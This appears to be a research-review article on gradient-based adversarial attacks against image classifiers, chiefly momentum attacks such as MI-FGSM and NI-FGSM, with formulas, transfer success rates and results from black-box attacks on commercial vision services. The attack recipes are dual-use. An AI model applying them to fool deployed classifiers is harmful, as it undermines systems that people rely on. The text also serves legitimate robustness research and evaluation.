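# Momentum-based iterative attacks and AutoAttack: how the adversarial robustness of image classifiers is measured

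## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and the first gradient attacks (2013–2017)

The adversarial robustness of an image classifier is its ability to keep classifying a picture correctly when someone alters it slightly to make the classifier fail. Researchers measure it by searching for small changes to a set of test images that make the classifier go wrong, then counting the images for which they find none. A weak search misses some of these changes and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Two papers changed how people run these tests. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced attacks that transfer much better from one model to another. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning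 and became the standard test. Both build on ideas from 2013 to 2017.

### Classifiers and small changes

To a computer an image x is a list of pixel values. A classifier, here always a neural network, turns that list into one score per class. These scores z₁, …, z_K are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

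$$J(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while a gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. The attack uses the gradient ∇ₓJ, which gives the rate at which the loss increases with each pixel value.

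Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, that makes a network put x + r into a chosen wrong class, and approximated the answer with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser. For every network and every image they tried, the search found a change that was hard to see. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network still classified about half the images correctly under noise heavy enough to make the digits barely readable, while adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. Some adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were built on, an effect called transfer. Of the examples built on one small network, 20.3%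 fooled a second, smaller one, which stronger random noise did not fool at all.

Robustness is only meaningful if the change to the image is limited, since an attacker could otherwise paint in a different object. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For images, what the attacker may do is usually defined by a norm and a maximum perturbation size ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, and under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε.

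*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ limit allows each value to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps (some papers write this as ε = 8). An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, moves each by a little over two steps. The ℓ2 limit also allows an attacker to shift a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Both limits are small enough that the true label should not change. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but defend it on the grounds that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

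An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts the wrong class the attacker chose beforehand.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 100 images in a test set. A weak attack breaks 30 of them, so the tester reports a robust accuracy of 70%. A stronger attack under the same limit breaks 55, and the figure drops to 45%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The true figure may be lower still, because some of the 45 surviving images may have adversarial examples that neither attack found. Running both attacks can help even when one is clearly better. If the weak attack breaks five images that the strong attack missed, the combined figure is 40%.

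True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice an attack gives an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. Certified methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value, especially for models whose training did not include the certification.

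Papers also report the attack success rate, the share of images on which the attack causes a mistake. Many papers count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, but Carlini and colleagues note that the convention varies. The choice can change the rate a good deal, so readers have to check which images a paper counts.

### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

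$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, upwards where that raises the loss and downwards where it does not. A linear model shows why the attack uses the sign. With weights w, a change η shifts the output by wᵀη, and under an ℓ∞ limit the largest possible shift comes from η = ε·sign(w). If the input has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, the shift is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves further. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m, or 96 times the effect of moving one input value of average weight across its entire range.

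At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' behaviour exactly along the line from an image towards its FGSM version. It found the two in different linear regions, with significantly more non-linearity in that direction than in a random one. This counts against the linearity explanation but not against the attack, which only needs the gradient to give a useful direction.

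For the ℓ2 limit the corresponding step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\frac{\nabla_x J(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x,y)\|_2}$$

A one-step attack relies on the best direction at the original image staying good out to ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead took many small steps of size α and computed a new gradient at each. They called this the basic iterative method, though most later papers call it I-FGSM.

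$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\}$$

The clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and inside the legal range. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a value that started at 100 and reaches 109 is reset to 108, and one that started at 250 cannot exceed 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and enough steps to reach the edge of the allowed region, which meant ten steps for ε = 8 and twenty for ε = 16. They also tried a targeted version that lowers the loss for the class the network considers least likely, so that a dog is classified as an aeroplane, for example, rather than as another breed of dog.

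Clipping is a special case of projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ the region is a box, and projection trims each value separately. For ℓ2 it is a ball, and projection shrinks the whole change back to length ε while keeping its direction (pixel values must still stay in their legal range). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the general recipe. Write P_S for projection onto the allowed region S; the ℓ∞ form is then

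$$x_{t+1} = P_S\big(x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard version of PGD, in which x₀ is a random point in S instead of the original image. PGD is otherwise nearly identical to I-FGSM, and Carlini and colleagues warn that reporting both as if they were independent tests adds little.

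Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They had run PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended at many different points with very similar loss values. This evidence was limited to those images and their own networks, and Croce and Hein later traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

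Their results show how much measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack scored 87.3% on unaltered images. At ε = 8, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. With more steps and restarts, accuracy on their MNIST network fell from 93.2% (one run of 40 steps) to 89.3% (twenty runs of 100 steps).

### What the attacker can see

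FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD all need the gradient of the model they attack, so using them directly is a white-box attack. Most robustness tests are white-box, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret.

A black-box attacker has no access to those gradients, but can compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model they control and transfer it to the target. The attacker can also query the target and use its outputs to construct the example. Some query attacks estimate the gradient numerically from the target's scores. Others see only the final label and search along the boundary between two classes, which takes many more queries.

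Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, combined the two. They started from a small set of images, queried the target for their labels, and trained a surrogate on them. They then generated new inputs in the directions where the surrogate's output changed fastest, queried the target again, and repeated the cycle. Adversarial examples computed on the finished surrogate fooled a network hosted by the company MetaMind 84.24% of the time, and models hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported that neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as surrogates for every type of classifier it studied except decision trees.

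### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The most durable defence has been adversarial training, which feeds the network adversarial examples, computed afresh against its current weights, while it is still learning. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions equal weight, and the error of their MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its general form: choose the weights θ that minimise the expected value of the worst loss an attacker can reach,

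$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x+\delta\in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training, so the defence is only as good as the attack used in training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, encountered this problem on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Their network, trained on one-step examples, had 73.9% accuracy against a one-step attack at ε = 16 but only 1.5% against the repeated version of the same attack. Mądry and colleagues therefore trained on PGD examples.

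Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Gradient attacks on such a model fail, so its measured robust accuracy is too high.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found it in the same ImageNet network. One-step training had made the loss surface curve sharply around each image, so the local gradient was a poor guide to where the loss was high. A one-step attack using the network's own gradients produced an error rate of 26.6%, while the same attack computed on an undefended network and transferred produced 36.3%. An attacker who can see the model should do at least as well as one who cannot, so a transferred attack that does better is a useful warning sign.

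### The puzzle of 2017

By 2017 it was clear that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks on the model whose gradients they used. Kurakin and colleagues had tested whether they also transferred better, using two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images using copy A at ε = 16, then tested copy B on them.

| Attack computed on A | Error of A | Error of B | Error of B, counting only images whose attack on A succeeded |
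|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Repeated, towards the least likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

The last attack fooled A on every image but had little effect on B. B's error was 32%, and Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of ImageNet images even when they are unaltered. How FGSM and I-FGSM compare on B depends on which images are counted. Among images that had already fooled A, FGSM was ten points ahead. Over all images the two were level, even though I-FGSM was 13 points ahead on A. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step methods were the best choice for a black-box attacker.

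Dong and colleagues found the same pattern across different architectures. I-FGSM examples computed on Inception v3 fooled that network on every image, while FGSM examples fooled it on 72.3%. Against ResNet-152, which has a different architecture, the I-FGSM examples succeeded on 16.2% of images and the FGSM examples on 25.3%. I-FGSM transferred better in two of the twelve pairings of undefended networks in their results, both with Inception v3 as the target. For instance, I-FGSM examples computed on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 on 35.8% of images, compared with 32.7% for FGSM.

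They explain this using terms from training. FGSM treats the loss as linear out to a distance ε from the image, so it "underfits" the model it attacks and often fails to fool it. I-FGSM greedily increases the loss at every step and can end at a local maximum specific to that network, so it "overfits". In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had suggested a similar possible explanation for iterative attacks but had not studied it further.

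## Momentum added to the repeated gradient attack (2017–2018)

Dong and colleagues had described I-FGSM's failure in terms borrowed from training, and they borrowed their remedy, momentum, from training too. The mathematician Boris Polyak introduced momentum in 1964 to speed up gradient descent. With momentum, each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. The method is usually compared to a heavy ball, which rolls through small dips that would trap a light one. The attack uses momentum to raise the loss rather than lower it. Dong and colleagues called this attack the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM.

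### The algorithm

The attacker chooses the perturbation size ε, the number of steps T and a decay factor μ, and sets the step size to α = ε/T. With ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale and ten steps, each step moves a pixel value by 1.6. The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x, with an empty running total, g₀ = 0. At every step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, divides it by its ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) and adds it to the total:

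$$g_{t+1} = \mu\cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}$$

The image then moves by α in the direction of the total's sign:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing each gradient by its norm keeps the late gradients from outweighing the early ones in the running total. Without the division they would, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is tiny while the network gives the correct class a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. I-FGSM doesn't need the division because it uses only the gradient's sign. Dong and colleagues noticed that gradient sizes varied from step to step, and they remark that any other norm would also work.

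A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ in the total. At μ = 0, only the latest gradient counts, and the attack is I-FGSM. At μ = 1, all gradients count equally. Above 1, older gradients count more. With μ = 2 and ten steps, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the final total, and the other nine weights add up to 511. The steps then mostly repeat the direction of the first gradient, so the attack comes close to FGSM.

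T steps of size ε/T cannot change a pixel value by more than ε, so the attacker only has to clip pixel values to their legal range. With this step size, however, I-FGSM changes a pixel value by the full ε only if the gradient for that pixel has the same sign at every step.

For the ℓ2 limit the step follows the running total itself, rescaled to length α:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\cdot\frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_2}$$

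A targeted attack accumulates the gradient of the loss for the chosen class y* and moves downhill (the formula printed in the paper lacks the gradient symbol in the numerator, evidently a misprint):

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y^{*})}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y^{*})\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

### An example with two pixels

In a simple example, an image has two pixel values, and the attack takes three steps of size 1 with μ = 1. The normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4), (−0.2, 0.8) and (−0.3, 0.7), and the position is the change from the original image.

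| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM step | I-FGSM position | Running total | MI-FGSM step | MI-FGSM position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.8) | (−1, +1) | (0, 2) | (0.4, 1.2) | (+1, +1) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.7) | (−1, +1) | (−1, 3) | (0.1, 1.9) | (+1, +1) | (3, 3) |

In a real attack, the third gradients would differ because the two images would be different by then. The example keeps the gradients equal to isolate the effect of the total.

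The second pixel changes in the same way in both attacks. On the first pixel, I-FGSM steps up once and then down twice, while MI-FGSM steps up all three times because the strong first gradient keeps the running total just above zero. MI-FGSM therefore keeps a steadier direction. The cosine similarity between its first and second steps is 1, meaning they point the same way, while for I-FGSM it is 0, meaning they are at right angles. MI-FGSM's perturbation also has a greater Euclidean length, √18 ≈ 4.2 compared with √10 ≈ 3.2, although the two perturbations are equal under the ℓ∞ norm because the largest change to any pixel is 3 in both. With μ = 0.5, the first gradient fades sooner, so the total for the first pixel turns negative at the third step and the attack ends between the other two, at (1, 3).

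### Results on ImageNet

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, all of which their seven networks classified correctly. Four of the networks had ordinary training. The other three came from Tramèr and colleagues, whose ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. All attacks used ε = 16, the iterative ones took ten steps, and μ was 1. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

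| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with three networks | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with four networks | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
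| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Adding momentum did not reduce I-FGSM's success on the surrogate and roughly doubled it on other networks. In the 24 pairings of the four surrogates with a different target network, MI-FGSM beat FGSM every time and more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate in 20. Its highest success rate in these pairings was 69.8%, for examples made on Inception-ResNet v2 and tested on Inception v3. Against adversarially trained networks, its success rate did not exceed 26.1%.

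Three further tests, all with Inception v3 as the surrogate, varied one setting at a time. As μ went from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, success on each black-box target rose until μ reached about 1, then fell. This fits the algebra above, since μ = 0 gives I-FGSM and μ = 2 is close to FGSM, and both transfer worse. As the number of steps went from one to ten, the transfer of I-FGSM declined gradually while that of MI-FGSM stayed high. As ε went from 1 to 40 with a step size of 1, success on ResNet-152 grew roughly linearly for all three attacks, but fastest for MI-FGSM, which can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller ε.

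The advantage has persisted on newer networks, but it is smaller. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran the three attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate with the same ε and ten steps. They report average success rates of 30.3% for FGSM, 27.7% for I-FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM, but these averages include the surrogate itself, where the iterative attacks almost always succeed. Over the other twelve targets, the averages are 28.7%, 21.7% and 33.1%. On a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite unlike ResNet's, MI-FGSM succeeded only 14.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for FGSM. On an adversarially trained network, the three success rates were within one percentage point of each other.

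### Attacking a model ensemble

An image that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another one. A model ensemble puts this to use: the attacker runs a single attack against K surrogates together, with weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to one. The question is what to average. Dong and colleagues average the logits,

$$z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z_k(x),$$

then compute one softmax and one cross-entropy loss from the result, and feed its gradient into MI-FGSM as before. They compared this with averaging the networks' probabilities, an earlier method, and with averaging their losses. In each trial they held one of the four ordinary networks out as the target and attacked the other three with equal weights. The success rates of MI-FGSM on the held-out network were:

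| Held-out target | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Logits also came first on every held-out network when the attack was FGSM or I-FGSM.

Against Inception v3, using an ensemble of surrogates helped about as much as adding momentum. With the best single surrogate, I-FGSM succeeded 37.8% of the time. Adding momentum raised that to 69.8%, using three surrogates instead raised it to 72.1%, and doing both raised it to 87.9%.

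Dong and colleagues explain the ranking briefly: logits capture the logarithmic relations between probabilities, so their average keeps more of each network's detailed output. The gradients give a more concrete reason. Write p_k for the probabilities of network k, p̄ for the softmax of the averaged logits, and 1_y for a list with a one at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient that reaches the logits of network k is then

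$$\underbrace{w_k(p_k-1_y)}_{\text{losses}},\qquad \underbrace{\frac{w_k\,p_{k,y}}{\sum_m w_m\,p_{m,y}}(p_k-1_y)}_{\text{probabilities}},\qquad \underbrace{w_k(\bar p-1_y)}_{\text{logits}}$$

Suppose there are two classes and two equally weighted networks. Network A still gives the correct class a probability of 98%, with a logit lead of 4, while the attack has already fooled network B, which gives it 12%, with a logit deficit of 2. The size of the gradient at each network's logit for the correct class is:

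| What the attacker averages | Network A | Network B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.009 | 0.440 | 2% |
| Probabilities | 0.016 | 0.095 | 14% |
| Logits | 0.134 | 0.134 | 50% |

When an attack averages the losses of two networks, its gradient comes almost entirely from the network that already misclassifies the image. Averaging the logits pushes both networks equally, so the attack also acts on the one that still classifies the image correctly. The pixel gradient also depends on each network's internals, but averaging logits did work better in the experiments.

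*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reaches the same ranking, also by analysing the gradients and confirming the result with experiments. It argues in part that averaging logits gives a stronger gradient overall. A stronger gradient can't be what helps MI-FGSM, which normalises the gradient and then keeps only the signs, so the balance between the networks is the better explanation.

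In a targeted attack, by contrast, the networks that resist are those that give the target class a low probability. Averaging losses pushes hardest on these networks, while averaging probabilities almost ignores them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that a team in the 2017 competition found that averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities in targeted attacks. The team's own explanation was that averaging probabilities ties the networks together inside a logarithm, which makes the loss hard to optimise.

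Weighting the surrogate networks equally has proved hard to improve on. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who call equal weights suboptimal, a plain average over four surrogates succeeded on 66.8% of attempts, and a method that adapts the weights to each network succeeded on 67.1%. The most successful method, at 74.1%, changed the surrogates instead, drawing many variants of a network from an estimated distribution over its parameters.

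Attacks using model ensembles also had some success against adversarially trained networks. Each of the three adversarially trained networks was held out in turn, with the other six networks as surrogates. In this test, 20 steps of MI-FGSM succeeded on 37.6% and 40.3% of images for the two versions of Inception v3 and on 23.3% for Inception-ResNet v2, compared with 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9% for I-FGSM. Each set of surrogates included the two other networks with the same kind of training as the target. Still, Dong and colleagues showed that the most robust ImageNet networks they knew of were vulnerable to an attacker with no access to them.

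Targeted attacks transferred far less often. At ε = 48, three times the usual limit, MI-FGSM made ordinary held-out networks predict the chosen class for 11.4% to 17.6% of images, while adversarially trained networks did so for less than 1%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a public contest in 2017 at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. It had separate tracks, and the final round drew 91 entries for untargeted attacks, 65 for targeted attacks and 107 for defences. The organisers ran every submitted attack program against every defence on 5,000 secret images in the style of ImageNet. The attack programs could not query the defences. They received images in batches of 100, with ε drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and had 500 seconds per batch. An attack earned a point for each image on which it fooled a defence, and its final score was the share of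 possible points it earned.

Dong and colleagues, competing as team TsAIL, won both attack tracks. Their untargeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with μ = 1 against a weighted average of the logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. Seven networks each had a weight of 1/7.25, and the eighth, an Inception v3 with an older form of adversarial training, had a quarter of that weight. The entry scored 78.2%, compared with 34.6% for the best baseline, FGSM.

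The targeted entry differed more from the published algorithm. Kurakin and colleagues describe a version that divides the gradient by its standard deviation, then rounds the running total to a whole number between −2 and 2, so each pixel can stay unchanged or move by one or two steps in either direction. For ε below 8, it ran 40 iterations against two networks; otherwise, it ran 20 against five. It scored 40.2%, while the best baseline scored 20.0%. The team had seen no transfer in targeted attacks, so it attacked public networks that it expected the defenders to use.

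Tramèr and colleagues released their adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 after the first round, and several leading defences processed the image and then passed it to this network. The winning attack's ensemble included the same network. Many of the attacks that counted as black-box were therefore close to white-box, and the 78.2% score overstates what MI-FGSM would achieve against networks the attacker did not have.

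The contest is weak evidence for momentum in particular. The runner-up in the untargeted track, Sangxia Huang, scored 77.7% with an iterated FGSM that averaged losses and applied small random distortions to the image before computing each gradient. The entry, as described, did not use momentum. Huang's worst result against any single defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for the winner. In tests at ε = 16, his examples fooled the two adversarially trained versions of Inception v3, neither of which was in his ensemble, on 62.8% and 58.1% of images. MI-FGSM's 37.6% and 40.3% came from different image sets and surrogates, so this is only a rough comparison, but random distortions seem to have helped at least as much as momentum. A follow-up paper, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), combined momentum with random distortions. Its attack averaged 73.0%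 against top defences and baselines from the contest, compared with 66.4% for the winning entry.

### Why momentum helps

Dong and colleagues observe that networks learn similar decision boundaries, which is why adversarial examples transfer. But the boundaries are not identical, so there may be small regions around an image that only the surrogate misclassifies. I-FGSM can get stuck in these local maxima, and momentum is meant to carry the image past them. They also compare computing an adversarial example to training a model, where the pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogates to the training data, and transfer to success on unseen data. Momentum and extra data both tend to help a model generalise, so momentum and extra surrogates should both improve transfer.

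Their evidence for the first account is that successive steps have a higher cosine similarity in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM, averaged over 1,000 images. Some increase was inevitable, because at μ = 1 two successive totals share all their terms except one. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the path, but it doesn't locate any pockets or show that the attack escapes from them. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) provides somewhat better support. It found a cosine similarity near zero among the gradients of the early steps, before the momentum has built up. If single gradients vary that much, their sum should follow any direction they share much better than any one of them does. Later attacks build on this by accumulating momentum before the real attack begins.

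Dong and colleagues also mention in one sentence a rival explanation, that steadier steps make the perturbation longer in the ℓ2 norm and a longer perturbation may transfer better. Both effects are present in the two-pixel example and in most of their experiments. For example, I-FGSM transfers worse with more steps, which they take as proof of overfitting, but part of the reason may be that its perturbation is shorter. With a step size of ε/T, a single step moves every pixel value the full distance, whereas ten steps partly cancel wherever the gradient changes sign.

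Length matters in practice. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent adversarial images to the commercial image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. Misclassification correlated above 0.8 with the perturbation's ℓ2 length, but at most 0.41 with its ℓ∞ size. Some of this reflects their choice of attacks, several of which look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate and so barely cross its decision boundary. Their second test is stronger evidence. They changed every pixel value by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, on a scale from 0 to 1, and redrew up to 1,000 times until a pattern fooled the surrogate. This method uses no gradient and gives the greatest possible ℓ2 length for its ℓ∞ size. It still caused misclassification rates of 39.1% at Google, 36.7% at Baidu, 25.4% at Alibaba and 16.5% at Amazon, higher than many gradient attacks with the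 same limit. However, the change is large, about 25 brightness steps, and they did not test MI-FGSM.

But length cannot fully explain the better transfer, because FGSM's single full-size step already makes the perturbation about as long as the ℓ∞ limit allows, and MI-FGSM still transferred better in all 24 pairings. The ℓ2 experiments support the same conclusion. In them, the one-step attack uses the whole permitted length, and the momentum attack can match it only if all ten steps point the same way. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, the one-step attack succeeded on 41.0% of images, the repeated attack on 39.9% and the momentum attack on 67.6%. The lead over FGSM must therefore come from a better direction. The lead over I-FGSM could come from both length and direction, and these experiments cannot separate the two effects.

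The analogy with generalisation fits the gain from extra surrogates. It also suggests that an attack run for long enough should overfit, as a model does when trained too long on the same data. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested this by raising MI-FGSM from 10 to 300 steps on a ResNet-50 surrogate. Transfer hardly improved on any target and fell on some, for instance from 34.5% to 30.4% on Inception v3, which suggests that momentum delays overfitting but does not prevent it.

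A more formal account is based on interactions between pixels. An interaction is the extra effect on the loss of changing two pixels together, compared with changing each separately. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves that momentum produces perturbations with smaller interactions than the plain repeated attack does. Such perturbations should depend less on combinations of pixels that affect only the surrogate. However, the proof covers a simplified attack that omits the sign and the clipping, and the sign accounts for most of MI-FGSM's extra length.

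If some of the gain comes from length, comparing attacks at equal ε favours those that fill the most of the permitted box, and these may also be the most visible. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) recommends plotting success against visibility over a range of settings instead of reporting one ε. It measures visibility with image-quality indices rather than human viewers.

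## Later momentum attacks and how well they transfer (2019–2026)

Most successors to MI-FGSM keep its running total of past gradients and its signed step but change where the attacker computes those gradients. They still need only the surrogate, though many compute dozens of gradients per step instead of MI-FGSM's one.

### Looking ahead

In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov published a variant of momentum that first moves along the accumulated direction and only then takes the gradient. If that direction is about to overshoot, the gradient taken further along can correct it in time. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, built this into MI-FGSM and called the result NI-FGSM:

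$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \alpha\mu\, g_t,\qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\tilde x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\tilde x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The attacker uses the look-ahead point x̃ₜ only to compute the gradient. The step itself starts from xₜ.

If NI-FGSM's formula is taken literally, its look-ahead jump is far too small to matter. A 299 × 299 image has 268,203 values, so after division by the ℓ1 norm, a gradient's entries have an average absolute value of about four millionths. Even ten such gradients would move a pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness step. The look-ahead has an effect only if the attacker divides by the mean absolute value instead of the sum. This choice changes the results of NI-FGSM but not those of MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient. NI-FGSM's results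 differ from MI-FGSM's by enough to suggest that the experiments divided by the mean.

Lin and colleagues ran MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM on Inception v3 with 4 to 16 steps, and NI-FGSM transferred better at every number of steps. The gain depends on the target, though. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021), NI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM in 11 of 12 pairings of ordinary networks. For example, attacks made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 51.7% of the time with NI-FGSM and 43.6% with MI-FGSM. Against adversarially trained targets, NI-FGSM did worse in 9 of 12 pairings.

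A second change in the same 2019 paper, averaging the gradients from five copies of the image at each step, helped more. The copies have their pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Moderately darkening an image changes a network's loss only a little, so the copies act somewhat like extra surrogate models. This raised NI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%.

### Gradients from nearby points

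Wang and He corrected each gradient with information from the neighbourhood of the image. Their attack, VMI-FGSM, draws N random points around the current image and compares their average gradient with the gradient at the image itself:

$$v_{t+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x J(x_t+r_i,y) - \nabla_x J(x_t,y),\qquad r_i \sim U[-\beta\varepsilon,\beta\varepsilon]$$

It adds the correction from the previous step to the gradient before normalising:

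$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)+v_t}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)+v_t\|_1}$$

The first correction, v₀, is zero. The paper calls v the "gradient variance", although it is a difference between two gradients, not a statistical variance. If the attacker used the correction from the current point, the local gradient would cancel, leaving only the neighbours' average. With the previous correction, the sum is the neighbours' average from one step ago plus the change in the local gradient since then.

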